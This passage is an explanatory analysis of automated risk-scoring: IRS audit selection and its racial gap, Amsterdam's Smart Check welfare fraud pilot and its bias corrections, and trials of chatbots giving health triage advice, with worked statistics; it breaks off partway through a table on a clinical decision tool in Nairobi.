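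It doesn't give every return the same chance. The first study deliberately included extra high-income returns, as Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* explains, so that researchers could draw conclusions about small groups. They then have to weight each return by the number of returns it represents. Suppose a country has 100,000 taxpayers:

| | Ordinary incomes | High incomes |
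|---|---|---|
| Returns filed | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Random audits | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each audit | 180 | 20 |
| Audits that found an error | 100 | 200 |
| Returns the selection model would have flagged | 10 | 50 |
| Flagged returns with an error | 8 | 40 |

The unweighted error rate in the sample is 300 in 1,000, or 30 per cent. With weights, the estimate is 100 × 180 + 200 × 20 = 22,000 errors, a rate of 22 per cent. The model would flag about 2,800 returns nationwide, and 2,240 of them would contain errors. Its precision would therefore be 80 per cent, but it would miss 19,760 of the 22,000 errors. An agency that audited only flagged returns could measure this precision but could not count the errors the model missed.

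The overall rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The estimate of precision is much less certain, because ten audits represent 1,800 of the flagged returns.

Random IRS audits for 2010 to 2014 showed that the share of people who understated their tax by at least $200 rose with income, and that the typical understatement also rose at the very top of the income range. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than any higher-income tenth of taxpayers. Audits still fall mostly on the richest and the poorest, according to Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*.

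### Predicting any error or the dollars owed

If one return has a 90 per cent chance of a $500 error and another has a 40 per cent chance of a $20,000 error, a model that predicts whether a return contains any error ranks the first higher. A model that predicts the size of the error in dollars ranks the second higher, because the expected error on that return is $8,000, compared with $450 on the first. Auditors who follow the dollar model will also audit more people who turn out to owe no additional tax.

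Black and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the random audits. They tested the models on random audits they had held back, letting each select 0.644 per cent of taxpayers, the average audit rate at the time.

| How the model ranks returns | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that found no significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error, simple model similar to the IRS's | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
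| Chance of an error, more flexible model | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Expected dollars, more flexible model | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |

A developer who wanted the fewest wasted audits would choose the model in the middle row, but its audits find the least money and include nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers. Predicting dollar amounts instead shifts audits towards the rich and more than triples the revenue.

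Audits of the rich cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million and chose the audits with the best return per dollar spent, nearly all of them fell on lower earners, whichever model made the predictions. But those audits are so cheap partly because the IRS chose to do them by mail and to treat a failure to reply as an admission.

### The racial gap in audits

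The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood:

odds that a taxpayer is Black = odds in the population × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people with how common it is among others. About 12 per cent of Americans are Black, which gives starting odds of 0.14. If someone's first name is three times as common among Black people, their surname twice as common and their neighbourhood four times as common, the odds rise to about 3.3, or a probability of 77 per cent. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false, but using neighbourhood alone gave similar results.

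The researchers then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first method counts the person above as 77 per cent of a Black taxpayer and 23 per cent of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap because it blurs the groups together. The second fits a straight line relating audits to the probability of being Black. This tends to overstate the gap because people with distinctively Black names may also be poorer and be audited more for that reason. Records for about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers, whose race appears in voter files, supported both expectations, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

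The IRS audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate than other taxpayers in tax year 2014, by an estimated 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others, a ratio of 2.9. On the higher estimate, the ratio was 4.7. The results were similar in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than other taxpayers, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than other people, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates. About 70 per cent of the gap comes from differences in audit rates among EITC claimants, although other ways of dividing up the gap put this share between 32 and 83 per cent. Black taxpayers made 21 per cent of EITC claims but received 43 per cent of the audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*.

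Race is not an input to the largely automated selection process, so deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause. To look for others, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate different selection rules, always auditing the same share of EITC claimants:

| Who gets audited | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
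| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual unpaid tax of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulation that uses that target comes close to what the IRS did.

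Black claimants were more likely to claim a child who didn't meet the rules. One likely reason is that they marry less often, and an unmarried partner may be unable to claim a child they help support. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from a different, disproportionately non-Black group of people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit.

This change differs from the one in Black and colleagues' experiment. Switching from predicting the chance of any error to predicting expected dollars, without changing the type of error, had no consistent effect on the racial gap in audit rates. It lowered Black claimants' audit rate relative to others' when the target was all unpaid tax, but raised it when the target was overclaimed credits.

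The target explains only part of the gap. Even perfect knowledge of who overclaimed the most credits would have produced a gap of about 1.1 percentage points among claimants, compared with almost 2 in reality. Poor data may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child is related to the claimant, but these records lacked the father's identity for 54 per cent of children on Black claimants' returns and 37 per cent on other claimants' returns. Black fathers who qualify are therefore more likely to look suspicious than other fathers who qualify.

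Changing the target would make audits more expensive, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Based on the study's figures, each audit would cost about $310 more but find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax. The change looks worth the cost, though the IRS wouldn't collect all of that money and would need more trained examiners to do the same number of audits.

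### The agency's response

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was "deeply concerned". By September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised to substantially reduce audits by mail of the EITC and some other credits in the 2024 fiscal year. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was piloting two other selection methods and had committed to publishing the results. Werfel later said the agency had dramatically reduced EITC audits, KSL reported.

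On the study's lower estimates, halving EITC audits without changing the selection method would shrink the overall gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers from 0.81 to about 0.42 percentage points. But the IRS would still audit Black EITC claimants at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants, so one can't tell from the total number of audits whether the selection method has improved.

Williamson and Chen (2026), in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*, report that the agency lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and has become less able to enforce the tax code. Black and colleagues' budget simulation suggests that an agency short of skilled examiners may fall back on cheap postal audits of the poor. Finding out whether the racial gap has narrowed would require repeating the 2014 analysis on recent returns.

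### Revenue now or reliable estimates

The IRS uses ordinary audits to bring in money and random ones to measure how much tax goes unpaid. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to do both with the same audits.

Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a model that predicts the unpaid tax on each return. It groups returns with similar predictions into bins, draws more often from the high-risk bins, and picks at random within each bin. A setting controls how strongly it favours risky returns. Because the agency knows each return's chance of selection, it can correct for the uneven sampling:

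average unpaid tax = sum over audited returns of (amount found ÷ chance of audit) ÷ number of returns

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tax returns, 100 are risky and each have a 50 per cent chance of an audit, while the other 900 each have a 5 per cent chance. The agency audits 50 of the risky returns and finds an average of $4,000, and audits 45 of the others and finds an average of $200. The plain average is $2,200 per audit. The formula gives ($200,000 ÷ 0.5 + $9,000 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,000, or $580 per return, which is right if the audited returns are typical of their groups.

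The weakness is that rare finds count for a lot. One unexpected $20,000 error on a low-risk return would raise the estimate by $400.

Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on the random-audit records for 2006 to 2014, treating these as the whole population. Each method selected 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, with the results available a year later. In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate over 20 repeats, and spread is its standard deviation.

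| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Bin sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Bin sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

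Bin sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits, with almost no bias. The revenue differences among the last four rows are within the margin of error.

An official who needs the best figure for a single year might prefer the method in the middle row. Combining bias and spread, its estimate would typically miss by about 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the steadier version of bin sampling. Both methods that target the highest predictions use the model to fill in the returns that nobody audited. Henderson and colleagues favour bin sampling because government policy calls for unbiased estimates and more data would reduce its spread. With 14,000 audits instead of 600, the spread should fall to roughly a fifth, while the bias of the middle row's method might not fall at all.

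The IRS now also uses AI models to select returns for research audits. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency's controls on these models did not fully match key accountability practices. These controls matter for fairness and also for the estimates, which are weighted correctly only if the IRS knows every return's chance of selection.

### The limits of random audits

More than half of the random audits in Henderson and colleagues' test changed the tax by less than $200. At that rate, over 7,000 people who made no significant error go through an almost line-by-line examination each year. This burdens them, but only about one return in 10,000 is randomly audited, and the IRS can use the results to spare many more people a pointless audit.

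A harder problem is that examiners miss some evasion. The IRS estimates the missed amount statistically, which raises its figure for individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO. Random selection removes the bias in who gets audited, but it doesn't help an examiner find an offshore account. Even for outright fraud, GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) gives only a wide range for the annual loss, from $116 billion to $304 billion.

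Black and colleagues acknowledge that random audits understate evasion by high earners. A model trained on data from these audits will probably still select too few high earners for audit. This problem should affect Elzayn and colleagues' results for EITC claimants less, unless examiners miss more errors among claimants of one race than another.

Few institutions can copy the IRS's random audits directly. Courts can't, so bail researchers compare strict and lenient judges instead. Doctors could offer a blood test to a random sample of patients, but not a risky biopsy. Welfare agencies can investigate a random sample of claims, much as the IRS does, but the claimants may have nothing else to live on while they wait.

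## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model in testing and in its pilot

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review welfare applications and refer suspicious ones to the city's enforcement staff, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to interviews or visit their homes. These investigations can delay payment, and more than half find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published in MIT Technology Review. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program intended to replace caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate. It passed its main bias test after a correction, but its errors affected different people in live use, and the city dropped it.

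Amsterdam's officials had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The whole cabinet resigned in 2021. Rotterdam had ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. Amsterdam gave the group its code and documents. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals.

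### How the city built Smart Check

The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. According to one internal projection, the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that in its simplest form adds up a separate contribution from each input:

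total = starting value + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input 15

The model converts the total to a risk score between 0 and 1, and Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Staff could see how much each input had added to an applicant's score, but not whether an input was acting as a proxy for nationality, because detecting that requires comparing the results for each group.

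Employees, not the model, decided whether to reject an applicant. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged case deserved an investigation, a second carried out the investigation, and an employee of another department decided on the benefit.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which raises the selective labels problem again because all of its examples were people someone had already chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the ordinary process. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

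### The city's measure of fairness

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared groups by their false positive share:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

The more usual false positive rate divides by the innocent members alone. For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports gives these results:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
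|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants in the last row and on non-Dutch applicants in the other three. On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who had done nothing wrong, they were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged.

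The two measures differ because the groups had different shares of applicants with nothing to investigate, which the figures imply were 53 per cent of the Dutch and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 14 per cent, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 26 per cent chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 35 per cent chance. A model could therefore pass the city's test and still flag innocent non-Dutch applicants more often than innocent Dutch ones.

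The measure does have the advantage that an agency can calculate it in live use from the outcomes of flagged applications and a count of applicants. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants were innocent, and nobody investigates them.

### Bias in the first tests, and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

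The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few agencies do. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a common version of this method, each case gets the weight

weight = cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual cases

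Suppose the training data contain 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and half of all cases are investigation-worthy. If group and outcome were unrelated, each combination of group and outcome would have 250 cases.

| | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
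| Non-Western, not worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Now suppose that 80 per cent of the non-Western applicants and 20 per cent of the Western ones have several registered addresses, and that within each group having several addresses is unrelated to errors. Before weighting, 56 per cent of people with several addresses are investigation-worthy, compared with 44 per cent of the rest, so a model would learn to treat several addresses as a sign of error and would mostly flag non-Western applicants. After weighting, both figures are 50 per cent, so the number of addresses no longer helps the model predict who is investigation-worthy.

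Reweighting works the same way whether or not the original difference between the groups was real. The weights would remove some of the caseworkers' prejudice if they had been too quick to find fault with migrants, but would remove true information if migrants really did make more mistakes on the forms.

On the old applications, Amsterdam's correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city corrected only for nationality, and men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong. When groups have different base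 rates, an imperfect model can't treat them equally on every measure, but a better model can narrow several gaps at once.

The city had some warning that fairness corrections might fall short. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020, in which a researcher named Goedhart compared several corrections and concluded that they don't always work as promised. She found that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

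Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also pointed out that correcting for one characteristic can miss bias against combinations of them. For example, a model might wrongly flag 15 of 100 Dutch men, 5 of 100 Dutch women, 5 of 100 migrant men and 15 of 100 migrant women. Men and women would then be wrongly flagged at the same rate, 20 in 200, and so would Dutch people and migrants. But a migrant woman would be three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a Dutch woman.

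### What welfare recipients told the city

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest group representatives. Staff first presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council advised the city to stop.

The council's objections appear on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. At the time, the model used year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and it thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also worried about the lack of democratic control.

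The developers removed age and some other inputs, but the council had objected to the whole experiment and stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the group was too emotional about the benefits system ever to approve. That seems unfair, because the council's argument was about proportion. If 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, the city would have to score about 33 people for each fraudulent application, even with a perfect model. A better reply to the council is that caseworkers already read every application, and until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, so the model might have reduced the intrusion, but only if it flagged fewer people.

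The complaint about democratic control was harder to answer. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

### Results of the live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications in a 2023 pilot, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives the pilot's dates as June to August, the Algorithm Register as April to July, and openresearch.amsterdam as April to August.

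The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each one alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two. The register's description fits the second account better. An enforcement employee checked the cases the model flagged, but this was not an independent opinion because the employee knew they had been flagged.

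The model flagged more applicants than the old process had, when the whole purpose was to flag fewer. Its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been. Its errors had also moved:

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, old applications | About equal | Men |
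| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

According to the more favorable summary on the city's platform, the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is probably more reliable because they worked from counts of right and wrong flags for each group, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran parts of the analysis. Both accounts of bias may be right, since a small pilot can show a gap that isn't large enough to rule out chance.

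### Why the errors moved

The extra flags are the easiest result to explain, because a threshold that suits a training set in which half the cases deserve investigation will be too low for ordinary applicants. Suppose 70 of 1,000 new applications deserve investigation and the model keeps its initial error rates for Dutch applicants, which imply that it caught 44 per cent of real cases. It would correctly flag 31 people and wrongly flag about 240, while caseworkers would flag about 70 in total. The pilot can't have gone that badly, because the share of correct flags held up, but the model still flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this.

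A higher threshold wouldn't explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting might, because the developers fitted the weights to old investigations and the correction may have overshot with new applicants. That could account for the shift against Dutch nationals, but it doesn't explain the change by gender well. The reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often on the old applications, then wrongly flagged women more often in the pilot. That change is more likely due to the applicants, the staff who judged the flags, or chance.

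The mix of applicants may well have changed. The old applications came from a year that included Covid lockdowns, when people may have needed welfare for different reasons than in the summer of 2023. This is conjecture, but the city could test it by comparing the model's 15 inputs across the two periods.

Chance could also plausibly explain the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent higher risk for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A 22 per cent higher risk would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18 per cent of men. Comparisons by nationality are even less certain if one group is much smaller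 than the other.

The least comfortable possible explanation is that staff prejudice against migrants made the model look biased against the Dutch. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that there was nothing to investigate. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have made a real error. If staff find fault with those 40 Dutch applicants but with 50 of the non-Dutch, the records will show 60 wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and 50 wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants. Such prejudice could also have produced the same pattern in the caseworkers' results. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the city could check by having other staff review the flagged cases without seeing names or nationalities.

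The disclosed figures show that the model flagged too many people and that its errors fell on different groups in testing and in the pilot, but not why either happened or whether the new pattern would have lasted.

### Whether the pilot was a success

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot because the city could not be certain that Smart Check didn't discriminate. The following April, the council agreed not to extend or develop Smart Check further.

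On one reading, this is how a limited pilot should work. The earlier test on old applications was safer for the applicants, but it couldn't show how the model would treat new ones. A small live trial can show this while limiting how many people a bad model affects. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can really be determined only once it has occurred. If she is right, some people have to be put at risk to find out, and 1,600 applicants is a small number in a city with about 35,000 people on welfare. Amsterdam spent roughly €535,000, by its own estimate, and stopped before use of the model became routine.

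The pilot worked better as a safeguard than as an experiment. The city switched off the caseworkers' screening, so it couldn't compare the model with the caseworkers, which was the comparison it most needed. It could have randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers and half to the model. The pilot also had too few cases. If the model wrongly flags about a tenth of the men, reliably detecting a 22 per cent difference between men and women takes around 6,400 applications, or one to two years at the pilot's pace. De Koning's team asked for about 12 more months, which was statistically reasonable, but they could have collected most of that evidence by running the model in the background while caseworkers made the decisions.

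Stopping the pilot also sent applicants back to caseworkers, whose errors fell more on women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council drafted in 2024, describes a plan to add random checks to those that staff make on suspicion, to learn whether bias affects enforcement.

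On the other reading, the city should never have built Smart Check. De Zwart told officials in November 2023 that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that they hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The pilot strongly supports his second point, because a model that flags more people without being more accurate gives applicants no benefit to offset the risk. It supports his first point less well, because one model with a badly set threshold can't show that every such model will discriminate.

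Some opponents' objections don't depend on error rates. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, which she said the council had always maintained. She wanted the city to address the cost of living and its own distrust of claimants instead. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants agencies to stop using them even before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions.

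A ban would not by itself end unequal treatment, because much of it can happen after someone has been selected. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, that Dutch media reported in October 2026. The analysis found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The severity of fines therefore needs to be checked separately from the choice of whom to investigate.

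Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart has suggested that the city build a program to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a program could also miss some groups more than others, but a false positive would usually lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

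## Chatbots for health advice, in exams and with users

When Amsterdam tested Smart Check, the city knew whose applications the model would score and which staff would check its flags. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, doesn't know who will use it or who will check its answers. A student with a headache and a parent with a feverish baby may ask the same model for advice, and each decides what to tell it and what to do with the answer.

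Many people who use chatbots for health advice are deciding whether to get medical help. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41 per cent of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider. *CARE-Bench* tests how well chatbots advise people on what care they need and how soon. A chatbot that is too reassuring may keep a sick person at home, and one that is too cautious may send a healthy person to hospital.

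### A randomised trial with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what care to seek. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

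The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to respond as if they were the patient at home. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

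| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

The control group chose the best action about as often as the people with chatbots. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that roughly 45 per cent of the control group named one.

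The gap is larger in the first column, but the second column matters more for health, because someone who calls an ambulance doesn't need to know the name of the disease. The models were mediocre on the second measure even without users. If every participant had copied the model's choice, about 56 per cent would have chosen correctly, instead of about 43 per cent.

The participants were healthy people, paid £2.25 each, reading about someone else's symptoms. A person who is ill might describe the symptoms more carefully, or be too frightened to. The control group worked under the same conditions, so using healthy participants is a bigger problem for the absolute percentages than for the comparison between groups.

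### Where information got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which splits the loss into two steps:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |

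On average, the first step cost about 26 percentage points and the second at least 34.

Part of the first loss came from what users left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only some of the important information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

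The second loss occurred when users had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 per cent of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39 per cent were relevant, so users chose only slightly better than they would have at random.

The way a chatbot writes may make it harder for users to choose what to do. *CARE-Bench* describes a reply to a dizzy user that combines self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. The user should next answer one question, but it appears at the end of the reply. A doctor grading the reply's medical content could find little wrong with it.

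### Why exams and simulated patients missed this

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 exam-style questions on the same conditions. The models usually reached the 60 per cent pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right. An exam question supplies the relevant symptoms and a short list of answers, so it skips both steps where information got lost.

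A developer might try to restore those steps at lower cost by having a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time and chose the best action 57 per cent of the time, well above the human results. Their results also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real users did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to those of real users.

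The simulated patients were too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten attempts to choose the correct action either all succeeded or all failed, whereas people given the same scenario made different choices. A language model probably also repeats more of the details in its instructions than a person would and misses fewer in a long reply.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

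Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking questions. But no published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with them, so nobody knows how much of the gap remains. The largest similar trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compared a DeepSeek chatbot with a search engine, but its results do not seem to be public.

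The evidence is better on how to fix the first step, in which users leave out information. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, a symptom checker raised the share of people who made the right decision about care from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent. With a language model, the share stayed at about 54 per cent. Users of symptom checkers typically answer a series of questions, which may explain the difference, though the trial wasn't designed to isolate the effect of those questions.

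*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of having a chatbot ask questions. Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who were asking about their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot. One was ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, told only to stick to health topics. The other four drew out more information, mostly by interviewing the user. The researchers counted a chatbot as correct if its five most likely diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the user. On average, the other four versions were about 28 per cent more accurate than ordinary Gemini. Accuracy did not differ significantly between chatbots that asked the standard questions doctors learn and those that chose their own.

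The SymptomAI lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. The accuracy figures don't show whether users picked the right diagnosis out of the five or went to the right place for care, the steps where Bean and colleagues found the larger loss.

Newer products may not have solved the problem. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It did recognise classic emergencies such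 as stroke, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

Playing down the symptoms in some variations multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice by 11.7. If 5 per cent of answers would otherwise have shifted, that would raise the share to 38 per cent. People often play down their own symptoms, so a test that describes every symptom neutrally would miss a failure that is probably common in use. But this study had no human users either, so it can't show whether a worried person would have ignored the advice and gone to hospital anyway. OpenAI may also have updated the product since.

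Google has begun testing a chatbot with patients in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance. They stepped in to correct the chatbot or add something in up to six conversations. Google's parent company paid for the study, which did not compare the chatbot with anything else. With 98 patients and no stops, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3 per cent.

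### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

GPT-4o was one of the models that failed to help the public in Bean and colleagues' trial. It did better in the clinics of Penda Health, a primary care company in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda used the model to build AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' work during a visit.

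Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed records of the visits and looked for errors. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Implied rate without the tool | Implied rate with it |
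|---|---|---|---|---|
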